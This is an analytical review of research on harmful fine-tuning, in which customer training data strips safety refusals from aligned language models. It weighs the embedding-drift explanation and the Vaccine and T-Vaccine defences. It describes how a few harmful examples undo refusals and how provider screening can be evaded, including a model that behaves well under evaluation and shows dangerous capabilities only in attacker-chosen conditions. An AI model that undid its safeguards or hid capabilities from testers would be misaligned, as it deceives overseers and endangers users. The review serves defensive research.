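# Harmful embedding drift as an explanation for how fine-tuning breaks safety alignment

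## Safety training, user fine-tuning and the attack to be explained

Large language models generate text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A model trained only to imitate large quantities of text will often answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, so developers train it further to refuse the harmful ones, which they call safety alignment. Customers often then fine-tune the aligned model, which means training it again on their own examples. If a few of those examples contain harmful answers, the model can go back to answering requests it used to refuse. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning, whether or not the customer intends harm.

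Harmful embedding drift is one proposed explanation. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) argued that fine-tuning on such data shifts the model's internal representations of the material on which it learned to refuse, and that this shift breaks the refusals. The paper also introduced a defence based on this idea, also called Vaccine. Other researchers have offered rival explanations, and judging between them requires knowing what happens to the model and how researchers measure it.

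### Two rounds of training

In the commercial service considered here, a provider keeps a language model on its own servers, trains a copy of it on examples that a customer uploads of the behaviour they want, and hosts the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the same group, divides the work into two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model on alignment data, which are harmful prompts paired with safe answers. In the user fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on whatever the customer has uploaded.

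The simplest method for both stages is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

−Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before it, added up over the answer. The loss is low when the model finds the given answer likely. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in a direction that lowers the loss.

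The loss is also used as a measurement after training. The alignment loss is the loss on the alignment data. When it rises, the model has become less likely to give the safe answers, which is usually described as forgetting them. The harmful loss is the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. When it falls, the model is learning to give such answers.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so Huang and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in both stages. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so training changes only the thin ones. At rank 8, which they used, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with nearly 17 million entries needs only 65,536 trainable numbers. They trained one set of thin matrices on the alignment data, merged it into the model, and then trained a new set on the user's data.

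A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new vectors for the next. The vector that a layer produces for an input is called a hidden embedding. Huang and colleagues use the output of each attention layer, the part of the model that combines information from different positions in the text. These vectors depend on the model's weights, so training on a customer's film reviews can change the hidden embedding of a prompt about weapons that appears nowhere in the reviews.

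### Who controls what

In this threat model, the user chooses the data but has no say over the training algorithm or its settings. The provider fully controls the training and may filter or alter the uploaded data, but must complete the alignment stage before any user's data exists. The harmful ratio, p, is the share of harmful examples in the upload. If a user uploads 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, 100 are harmful and 900 belong to the user's ordinary task.

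A provider could in principle repeat the safety training after every fine-tuning job. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives two reasons why providers usually do not: the alignment dataset is large, so repeating the training for each customer costs too much, and the extra training may damage the skill the customer paid for. An alignment-stage defence is appealing because the provider applies it once, during safety training, so its cost does not grow with the number of customers. However, it has to work against user data that nobody has seen yet.

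Customers may cause harm deliberately or accidentally. The survey treats accidental harm as more common. It happens when a customer collects data from real use, some of which is harmful, and cannot filter it out. In the deliberate case, the survey imagines a customer who wants to frame the provider. The harmful answers would come from the provider's own servers, so the provider could hardly deny responsibility for them.

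Several groups reported the attack independently in 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, as judged by GPT-4.

Providers now check both the training data and the finished model. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company screens uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, and the job fails if the screening detects such content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar test of each finished model in 13 safety categories, with a pass threshold for each category.

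How much this screening catches depends on the filter and the data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful training examples through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the prompts and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so a better filter stops the crude version of the attack. But *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that filters which examine training data one example at a time can miss subtler harmful content. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that tests of the finished model can also miss an attack, because a model may behave well under evaluation and reveal dangerous capabilities only under conditions known to the attacker.

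Providers can also mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones, the share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, but the model was still far less safe than before fine-tuning.

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers in February 2026 (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*), and Google Cloud lets customers train Gemini models on datasets they supply (*Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*).

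### More harmful data, more harmful answers

The main measurements in the Vaccine paper come from Llama2-7B, an open Meta model with seven billion weights. Huang and colleagues started from the version without safety training and aligned it themselves on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. As the later survey explains, they needed to know exactly which data had aligned the model to track the alignment loss on that data afterwards.

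The user's task was SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model has to label "positive" or "negative". Each upload contained 1,000 examples, of which a share p were harmful examples from BeaverTails and the rest came from SST2. Fine-tuning ran for 20 passes over the data. A second copy of Llama2-7B, which had received no safety training, went through the same fine-tuning.

They then measured the model's harmful score and fine-tune accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a moderation model labels unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the user's task. In this experiment, the harmful score was based on 500 prompts, and fine-tune accuracy was the percentage of 500 test sentences that the model labeled correctly.

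| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT-aligned model | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Harmful score, never-aligned model | 34.2 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, SFT-aligned model | 94.2 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, never-aligned model | 95.6 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |

The aligned model's harmful score rises with each increase in p, from 48.6 on clean data to 60.0 when a fifth of the data is harmful. Its accuracy on film reviews stays within a point of 94. Huang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because a customer or provider who checked only task accuracy would see nothing wrong.

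With 500 prompts, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the step from 48.6 to 49.8 could be due to the sample of prompts, but the full rise of 11.4 points is too large for that. Huang and colleagues report no error bars and argue that repeating the experiment across many settings serves the same purpose. Randomness in training is a separate source of uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined how much safety scores for 150 fine-tuned models change with trivial differences such as the random seed, and concluded that fine-tuning makes safety evaluations less consistent.

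How well a model is aligned before the attack also matters. A model that gives unsafe answers to almost half of all harmful prompts after fine-tuning on clean film reviews is weakly aligned by commercial standards. Providers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Huang and colleagues left it out for lack of computing resources, and list this among the paper's limitations. They therefore measured how much further fine-tuning weakens safety training that was already limited, whereas Qi and colleagues saw safety training fail in well-defended commercial models.

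### One-word answers and the dispute over benign data

In the first column of the table, the model that never had any safety training scores 34.2 after fine-tuning on clean data, well below the aligned model's 48.6. Taken at face value, this odd result would mean that safety training made the model more dangerous.

Huang and colleagues traced the result to the form of the answers. Before any fine-tuning, the unaligned Llama2-7B had a harmful score of 72.6. Fine-tuning on SST2 then trained it to reply to everything with a single word. Asked how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit", which the moderation model labelled harmless. Ten harmful examples in 1,000 were enough to teach it full sentences again, and the score rose to 65.6. The aligned model had learned to write complete answers from its alignment data, and it kept that ability when fine-tuned on the film reviews.

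The harmful score depends on both the model's willingness to help with a harmful request and its ability to write a usable reply. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over benign data did not always make a model more harmful, and they suspected that overfitting had impaired its ability to produce harmful answers too. A low score after narrow training can therefore mean that the model has lost the ability to write a usable reply, so comparisons are safest between models that still answer in sentences.

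Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful examples and reported "a consistent degradation of safety across all evaluated cases". After one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, Meta's own aligned version of Llama-2-7b. With Dolly, another instruction dataset, the shares rose to 23.9% and 12.1%, and with a set of instructions about images, the Llama model's share rose from 0% to 18.8%. Huang and colleagues used the one-word answers to dispute Qi and colleagues' finding, arguing that benign fine-tuning does not necessarily degrade safety and that the outcome depends on the model and the dataset.

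The two statements are compatible because Qi and colleagues wrote about the cases they had evaluated, none of which was a one-word classification task. The counterexample is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that never had safety training has no alignment to lose. The aligned model provides better support. Huang and colleagues add in a footnote that clean data did not effectively break its alignment on any of three datasets. Their survey also shows that its harmful score barely changes during training on pure SST2 but rises sharply during training on purely harmful data.

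Even this evidence depends on the training settings. Huang and colleagues say in the survey that they chose a small learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, partly because it kept fine-tuning from raising the harmful score much. Qi and colleagues had found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the damage from benign data. LoRA may also have limited the increase in the harmful score. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety can collapse after 100 benign examples while general ability declines only mildly. They also report that LoRA softens this early collapse but protects less as the amount of fine-tuning grows.

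Later work mostly agrees with Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on benign data can compromise safety, while accepting that the choice of data matters. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies in which benign samples from standard instruction datasets had this effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) highlights the choice of examples. It describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who selected benign examples that resembled harmful data in a model's internal representations or in their effect on its weights, and found that fine-tuning on them degraded safety.

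The Georgia Tech group has also changed its position. Its survey now accepts that benign data might cause the same loss of safety and treats this as the special case p = 0, where p is the share of harmful examples. This case is a problem for any account that ties the loss to that share, because some models lose their refusals even when it is zero.

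## What embedding drift is and the evidence that it breaks refusals

The harmful score and the alignment loss measure a model's outputs, so Huang and colleagues compared the model's hidden embeddings before and after user fine-tuning to see what had changed inside it.

### Measuring the drift

The measurement needs two copies of the model, one from just before user fine-tuning and one from after it. Both copies process the same alignment data, and the vectors to compare are the outputs of the attention layers. If a layer in the first copy produces the vector e for some input, and the same layer in the second copy produces e′, the embedding drift is the L2 norm of the difference,

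‖e′ − e‖ = √((e′₁ − e₁)² + … + (e′_n − e_n)²).

This is straight-line distance in n dimensions, where n is 4,096 for Llama2-7B. If the model has had no safety training, the first copy is the pre-trained model.

The harmful score is measured on unseen prompts, so drift on the alignment data can explain a higher score only if the embeddings of those prompts drift similarly.

A drift value means little by itself because it depends on the original length of the vectors and on how researchers combine the distances from many layers and thousands of inputs. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), for example, averages drift over the layers. Comparisons are safest within a single experiment, where the model and the averaging method stay the same.

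### Why any fine-tuning moves the embeddings

Much of what a layer does is to multiply a vector by a matrix of weights. Take one such matrix W and an input x, so that the output is Wx. Fine-tuning adds some matrix D to the weights, and the output becomes

(W + D)x = Wx + Dx.

The drift is the vector Dx, and the measurement records its length.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Let x = (1, 2), and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and −0.2. The output is (1, 2) before fine-tuning and (1.1, 1.6) afterwards. The drift is Dx = (0.1, −0.4), which has length √(0.01 + 0.16), or about 0.41.

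The same D moves different inputs by different amounts. The input (2, 1) is as long as (1, 2), but D moves it by (0.2, −0.2), a distance of only 0.28. An input for which Dx is zero does not move at all. Under LoRA at rank 8, D affects an input only through its components along eight directions learned in training. Fine-tuning on film reviews may therefore move a prompt about weapons a long way or hardly at all, depending on how large the components of the prompt's vectors are along those directions.

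In deeper layers the input has also moved, because earlier layers have changed. If the input shifts from x to x + d, the drift in the output is

(W + D)(x + d) − Wx = Dx + Wd + Dd.

Suppose the output of the small example enters a second layer with the same W and D. Fine-tuning moves the second layer's output from (1, 2) to (1.21, 1.28), a drift of 0.75. If fine-tuning had left the second layer's weights unchanged, its output would still have drifted by 0.41, so a large drift late in the model does not show that the late layers changed. Real attention layers also mix information from different positions in a non-linear way, and may shrink or enlarge a shift.

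Huang and colleagues present the one-layer version of this derivation as the "fundamental reason" for harmful embedding drift. However, the derivation does not depend on the data being harmful. Any update to the weights, whether from film reviews or instructions for making weapons, produces a drift of Dx. The algebra explains why embeddings move, but experiments are needed to determine whether harmful data moves them further and whether that movement is what breaks refusals.

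### The evidence from fine-tuning runs

Huang and colleagues offer three observations, all as plots, so the evidence consists of trends.

The main evidence comes from runs on film reviews with harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2. As the ratio increased, the aligned model's embedding drift and alignment loss rose markedly, and the harmful score rose too. Huang and colleagues proposed that the drift made the model forget its safe answers. They suggested that an embedding that has moved far enough "may no longer encode the right information of the input".

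The fine-tuned models still labelled film reviews accurately and gave relevant answers to harmful requests. When asked for the scariest way to discipline a dog, for example, the SFT-aligned model recommended a shock collar and explained what it does. The drifted embeddings therefore still carried the content of the question. If drift caused the models to stop refusing, it must have damaged something more specific, such as whatever marks a request as one to refuse.

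A second plot shows the drift and the alignment loss during a single fine-tuning job with 10% harmful data. The job made 20 passes over 1,000 examples, with five examples per step, for a total of 4,000 steps. The drift began to climb at about step 1,000, after the fifth pass, and the alignment loss at about step 1,500, midway through the eighth. Huang and colleagues consider the two rises to roughly coincide, and say this supports drift as the "main reason" the alignment loss rises.

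The drift increases before the alignment loss does, which is consistent with drift being the cause, but the loss would probably have lagged in any case. Huang and colleagues had chosen settings that brought the alignment loss close to zero by the end of safety training. Near such a minimum the loss is almost flat, like the bottom of a bowl, where a point a tenth of the way from the centre to the rim is only about a hundredth of the rim's height. Small early shifts in the embeddings would therefore show up in the drift immediately but barely change the loss. Other measures of change, such as how far the weights have moved, would also increase before the loss, so the delay does not favour drift over them.

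The last observation comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Each point represents one alignment example. When the harmful ratio is high, the points move in a common direction. Huang and colleagues reproduce these plots in their survey and note that embeddings drift less in models trained with the Vaccine defence.

Finding that the embeddings of alignment examples drift in the same direction would be more informative than finding that they drift further. If they all moved the same way, fine-tuning would be making one systematic change to how the model represents harmful prompts, whereas random damage would scatter them. t-SNE is poorly suited to showing this because it preserves neighbourhoods but distorts distances and directions, so points that move together in the plot may not have moved in parallel in the original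 4,096 dimensions. Comparing the shift vectors directly, for example by measuring the angles between them, would show whether they moved in the same direction.

### How far the evidence supports a causal claim

Huang and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim that harmful embedding drift breaks alignment. They call it "a probable cause" in the abstract of the Vaccine paper and "the cause" in the list of contributions, but in the analysis they "conjecture" that it is responsible. In the 2026 version of their survey, they call drift only a plausible reason for the rise in harmful score, and a falling harmful loss "also a plausible reason". They also list as an open question whether all harmful fine-tuning attacks cause embedding drift.

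The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Drift, alignment loss and harmful score all rise with the harmful ratio, but many other quantities would too, because a higher ratio means more training on harmful answers, which changes the model's weights, embeddings and behaviour together. The correlation also rests on five harmful ratios, without repeated runs or error bars to show how much the drift varies by chance.

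The correlation is harder to interpret because the alignment data and the harmful examples both came from BeaverTails. Raising the harmful ratio therefore added harmful answers and also replaced film reviews with prompts that closely resemble the alignment prompts. Training on similar prompts is likely to move the embeddings of the alignment prompts whatever the answers are. Adding BeaverTails prompts with safe answers in the same proportions could separate the two effects. If the drift rose just as much, it would depend on the subject of the training data rather than its harmfulness.

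The never-aligned model gives some reason to suspect this. It had no safety training to lose, but its drift still rose with the harmful ratio, though less than the aligned model's. At least part of the rise must therefore come from something other than the loss of alignment. The never-aligned model was also by far the more harmful of the two once the data contained any harmful examples, despite its smaller drift.

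Huang and colleagues reasonably answer that an aligned model has to move further than a never-aligned one because fine-tuning must first overwhelm the pattern that the model learned from the alignment data. On that reading, drift measures the distance from a safe starting point, which the never-aligned model never had. The hypothesis survives, but drift can then at most indicate how much safety an aligned model has lost, and cannot rank different models by how harmful they are.

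Another difficulty is that one model can evidently fit its alignment data much better than another after fine-tuning and be no safer on new prompts. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of their defence, two of the resulting models ended fine-tuning with alignment losses of 0.0437 and 0.0075, but both had a harmful score of 54.40. Two models with stronger settings had losses of 0.0065 and 0.0089, and the one with the higher loss had the lower harmful score, 44.2 against 49.0. These are single runs scored on 500 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

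This is less surprising given that safety training made 50 passes over the alignment data, enough for a model to memorise many of the answers. Fine-tuning may leave memorised answers intact while breaking refusals of unfamiliar requests, or the model may never have learned to refuse unfamiliar requests reliably. Huang and colleagues measured drift on the same memorised examples, so their drift results may not apply to unfamiliar requests either.

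### Three claims about drift

Much of the disagreement over embedding drift comes from failing to distinguish three claims of very different strength: that some drift must occur when refusals fail, that the amount of drift predicts the harm, and that limiting drift preserves refusals.

Some drift must occur, almost by definition. A language model chooses its next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. Lu and colleagues give the score of a token t as h·w_t, where h is the final hidden state (the last layer's output vector) and w_t is a fixed vector for that token. If fine-tuning leaves the token vectors unchanged, it can change the scores for a given text only by changing h.

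In the Vaccine experiments, Huang and colleagues attached LoRA only to the attention layers, so every other part of the model computed the same function as before. Had all the attention outputs stayed the same, h would have stayed the same, and so would the answers. If the model answers an alignment prompt differently after fine-tuning, its attention outputs on that prompt must therefore have drifted, whatever the underlying cause. This partly answers the survey's open question, because an attack that changes such answers will always produce some drift, although the drift may appear outside the attention outputs if the attack alters other parts of the model. For the same reason, finding drift in a model that has lost its refusals is very weak evidence that drift explains the loss.

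The amount of drift measures distance but not direction, so whether it predicts the harm has to be tested empirically. In the small example, if the final hidden state is (1, 2), the token that begins a refusal has the vector (0, 1), and the token that begins a harmful answer has the vector (1, 0), then the scores are 2 for refusing and 1 for complying. If these are the only two tokens, the model refuses with a probability of 73%.

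| Shift in the hidden state | Drift | Score for refusing | Score for complying | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| (0.1, −0.4) | 0.41 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 62% |
| (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 82% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 73% |

Of three shifts of practically the same length, one makes the model less safe, one makes it safer, and one leaves its safety unchanged. The amount of drift can therefore predict harm only if fine-tuning tends to push the embeddings in directions that weaken refusals, so that larger shifts usually do more harm. The runs on film reviews are consistent with this, but only for one aligned model and one kind of harmful data. A stricter test would compare harmless datasets, since some instruction datasets without harmful examples weaken refusals, while the film reviews barely do. If the amount of drift is a good predictor,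 it should be larger for the datasets that weaken refusals.

A defence that limits drift is useful only if doing so preserves refusals. Eliminating drift would preserve them, because a prompt whose embeddings do not change gets the same answer. But customers pay for the model to change, so a provider can only reduce drift, and the table shows that even a small shift can lower the probability of a refusal. Suppressing drift may also be useless even if drift predicts the loss of refusals well. If learning harmful answers causes both, the model may still learn those answers in another way.

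Vaccine-trained models drift less, but this does not establish that drift breaks refusals, because the defence changes the whole of safety training and may help for other reasons. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) still built on the idea in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combining Vaccine with a second defence on the premise that harmful fine-tuning damages alignment by shifting the attention outputs. They used only ten prompts and one run per configuration, so their results are weak evidence about the premise. Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by keeping drift low while a model trained on harmful examples, and the harmful score still rose.

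## Vaccine, the defence that trains a model to tolerate drift

If drift in the hidden embeddings breaks refusals, a provider could protect a model by training it to give safe answers even when its embeddings have shifted. The provider cannot predict which way a customer's data will shift the embeddings, so Vaccine trains the model against the most damaging shift within a set size limit.

### The min-max problem

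Let ε_l be a vector added to the output of attention layer l, and let ε be all these vectors joined end to end. Huang and colleagues look for weights w that solve

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} A(w, ε),

where A(w, ε) is the average alignment loss of a model with weights w when ε disturbs its embeddings. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that does most to make the model forget its safe answers. The outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low despite that perturbation. The limit ρ applies to all L layers together, so ‖ε₁‖² + … + ‖ε_L‖² can be at most ρ².

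Finding the exact worst perturbation at every training step would be far too slow, so they treat the loss as linear in the perturbation:

A(w, ε) ≈ A(w, 0) + g₁·ε₁ + … + g_L·ε_L.

Here g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer l. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length gives the rate. If g is all the layer gradients joined end to end, the added terms come to g·ε, which cannot exceed ρ‖g‖. They reach that value when ε has length ρ and points the same way as g, so the perturbation for each layer is

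ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖.

For example, take a model with two layers, whose gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and let ρ = 2. The joined gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The perturbations are 2 × (3, 0)/5 = (1.2, 0) and 2 × (0, 4)/5 = (0, 1.6), and their joined length is 2. The predicted increase in the loss is 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. If only the second layer were perturbed, by the full length of 2, the predicted increase would be 8. When Akram and colleagues rebuilt the method, they normalised each layer separately, which would give each layer here a perturbation of length 2.

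The formula gives a perturbation of length ρ however small the gradients are. If both gradients were a thousand times smaller, the perturbations would be the same and the predicted increase would be 0.01. The model therefore still has to withstand a full-sized perturbation late in safety training, when the alignment loss is close to zero. The linear approximation is least reliable then, because near a minimum the change in loss depends more on curvature than on slope.

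### Two passes per training step

Each training step runs the same small batch of alignment examples through the model twice. The first forward pass computes the loss, and the first backward pass computes its gradient with respect to each attention layer's output. These gradients determine the perturbations ε_l, but the weights do not change yet. The second forward pass adds each ε_l to its layer's output. The second backward pass computes the gradient of the new loss with respect to the weights, which the optimiser uses to update them. In the code that Huang and colleagues published, a hook adds the perturbations and is removed at the end of the step, so the finished model runs without them.

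The trainable weights are the LoRA matrices. Huang and colleagues use one set for alignment data and another for user data, a method they call Double-LoRA. They also tried training a single set through both stages. With 10% harmful data among the film reviews, Vaccine's harmful score was 48.9 with two sets and 55.2 with one. SFT with two sets scored 55.7, so Vaccine's advantage over it on this task depended on using separate sets. On maths problems, a single set did slightly better than two.

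Vaccine closely resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss and then updates the model with the gradient found there. Vaccine does the same but perturbs the embeddings instead of the weights. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, also perturbs hidden embeddings and, according to Huang and colleagues, solves the same min-max problem. It searches for the perturbation over several steps, while Vaccine uses one, and it is meant to remove harmful knowledge after an attack rather than prepare a model beforehand.

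### How much Vaccine helps

Huang and colleagues also put a Vaccine-aligned model through the film-review experiment.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 42.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| Difference in percentage points | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

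The benefit peaks at 9.8 points and shrinks to 3.4 when a fifth of the data is harmful. With 500 test prompts per model, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the smallest gap could be due to chance. Vaccine lowers accuracy on the film reviews by at most 1.8 points.

Two simpler defences, both applied during user fine-tuning, had lower harmful scores than Vaccine at p = 0.2. Mixing 500 alignment examples into the user's data gave a harmful score of 53.6 and kept accuracy at 94.6. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety training, gave a score of 50.6, but accuracy fell to 80.6. Unlike Vaccine, both add work to every fine-tuning job.

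The Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8 before any user fine-tuning. The attack with 10% harmful data raised it by only 4.4 points, to 48.2, so most of the remaining harm predates the attack. Vaccine also leads SFT by 6.2 points on clean data, which has no harmful examples to resist. Some of this lead may come from better initial safety training, but Huang and colleagues don't report the SFT model's score before user fine-tuning, so this can't be checked.

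Vaccine seems to have delayed the damage more than it limited it. Between p = 0 and p = 0.05, its harmful score rose by 0.4 points, while SFT's rose by 4.0. But by p = 0.2, Vaccine's score had risen by 14.2 points and SFT's by 11.4.

Huang and colleagues also tested three other user tasks: sorting news articles into four categories (AGNEWS), solving school maths problems (GSM8K) and answering open-ended requests (AlpacaEval). For AlpacaEval, accuracy means how often ChatGPT preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

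| User task | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 52.8 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| News articles (AGNEWS) | 52.6 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 68.4 | 65.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 67.8 | 54.0 | 43.1 | 44.2 |

The paper gives p = 0.1 as the default for these runs, but the film-review scores match its results for p = 0.05. Vaccine helps by 10 to 14 points on three of the tasks but by only 3.4 on the maths problems. The maths run used at least four times as many examples and 50 passes over the data instead of 20, so the model trained on harmful answers at least ten times as often. This fits the film-review runs, where Vaccine also lost most of its advantage as harmful training increased.

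Vaccine roughly doubles the time for each step of safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama2-7B on an A100 graphics card, and uses about 0.1 GB more memory. The provider needs this extra time and memory only once.

### The size and direction of the perturbation

The provider has to choose ρ before seeing any user data. At values of 0.01 to 1, harmful scores were 54.4 to 56.8, no better than SFT. They fell to 49.0 at ρ = 2, 46.2 at ρ = 5 and 44.2 at ρ = 10, while accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.6 to 92.8 and then 89.0. A larger ρ also makes safety training harder to complete. The alignment loss at the start of user fine-tuning was 0.0040 with the smallest ρ and 0.0077 with the largest. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this need for careful tuning among the weaknesses of such defences.

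Huang and colleagues replaced the perturbation with random Gaussian noise to see whether its direction mattered. Noise with a variance of 0.001 gave a harmful score of 56.4, about the same as SFT. At a variance of 0.005, the harmful score was still 56.0 and accuracy had dropped to 73.8%. A variance of 1 cut the harmful score to 16.6, but the model labelled only 46.6% of film reviews correctly, no better than chance.

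The random noise was probably much larger than Vaccine's perturbation. If the noise was added to every coordinate of all 32 attention outputs, a variance of 0.001 would give it a length of about 11 for a single token, compared with a total length of 2 for Vaccine's perturbation. The smaller perturbation worked better because it pointed in a direction that raised the alignment loss. Robustness to random shifts seems to offer little protection, even when those shifts are large.

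A faster version of Vaccine complicates this. Huang and colleagues searched for a new perturbation only once every 100 steps, and training then took only 2% longer than with SFT. The harmful score was 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for SFT. Even searching once every 10,000 steps gave a score of 53.2.

Safety training with the usual settings lasts 20,000 steps, and in the algorithm as printed, the steps between searches are ordinary SFT. It is hard to believe that two perturbed steps lowered the harmful score by 6 points. Perhaps the program kept using an old perturbation between searches, which would mean the direction need not closely match the current batch. Otherwise, single runs may differ by several points by chance, and many of the gaps in the paper would be less reliable than they look.

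### Targeted Vaccine

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether every layer needs a perturbation. When they perturbed only about the first 20 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the harmful score after an attack was 14.60, compared with 23.75 when they perturbed all 32. They concluded that the last layers matter little for safety and that perturbing them weakens the defence.

Because ρ limits the total length of the perturbation, perturbing fewer layers also allows a longer perturbation in each. If all the gradients were equally long, perturbing 20 layers instead of 32 would make each layer's perturbation about 26% longer. In the original Vaccine experiments, raising ρ from 2 to 5 lowered the harmful score by only 2.8 points, so the longer perturbations probably explain little of the 9-point improvement. The late layers may still matter to safety. Training still exposes them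 to disturbed embeddings, because a shift in layer 20 changes the input to every layer after it.

Their defence, T-Vaccine, uses harmful data to choose the layers. It measures the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to each layer's output and chooses layers at random, with probabilities proportional to the lengths of these gradients. If three layers had gradients of length 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities for a single draw would be 60%, 30% and 10%. In Llama2-7B, the last 10 layers had much shorter gradients than the first 20, so T-Vaccine chooses them less often.

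At each step, T-Vaccine selects eight layers to perturb and train, and freezes the rest. It recalculates the selection probabilities every 200 steps. Freezing most of the model cuts memory use from Vaccine's 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, so safety training for a model with seven billion weights fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB. T-Vaccine also requires some harmful answers (Liu and colleagues used 200), whereas Vaccine needs only alignment data.

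They tested the defences on film reviews with up to 40% harmful data.

| Harmful ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, SFT | 1.0 | 14.4 | 30.9 | 71.9 | 79.2 |
| Harmful score, Vaccine | 1.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 | 45.7 | 59.9 |
| Harmful score, T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 4.4 | 15.0 | 30.3 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine also beat Vaccine by 18.0 points on news articles and 16.4 on maths problems, with similar accuracy on both tasks. On Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, SFT alone scored 2.6 after the attack, so there was almost no room for either defence to improve on it.

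The SFT model scores 1.0 on clean data here, compared with 48.6 in the original Vaccine experiment. Both teams used Llama2-7B, 2,000 alignment examples and LoRA at rank 8, but their alignment data differed. Huang and colleagues took answers labelled safe directly from BeaverTails, while Liu and colleagues used an enriched version by Domenic Rosati and colleagues. *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a BeaverTails dataset that pairs each unsafe question with a safe answer, such as a refusal or an explanation of why answering would be harmful. Training on such answers is the most likely reason for the lower score. In *Booster* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues also found that an SFT model trained on the enriched data scored only 1.3 after fine-tuning on clean film reviews.

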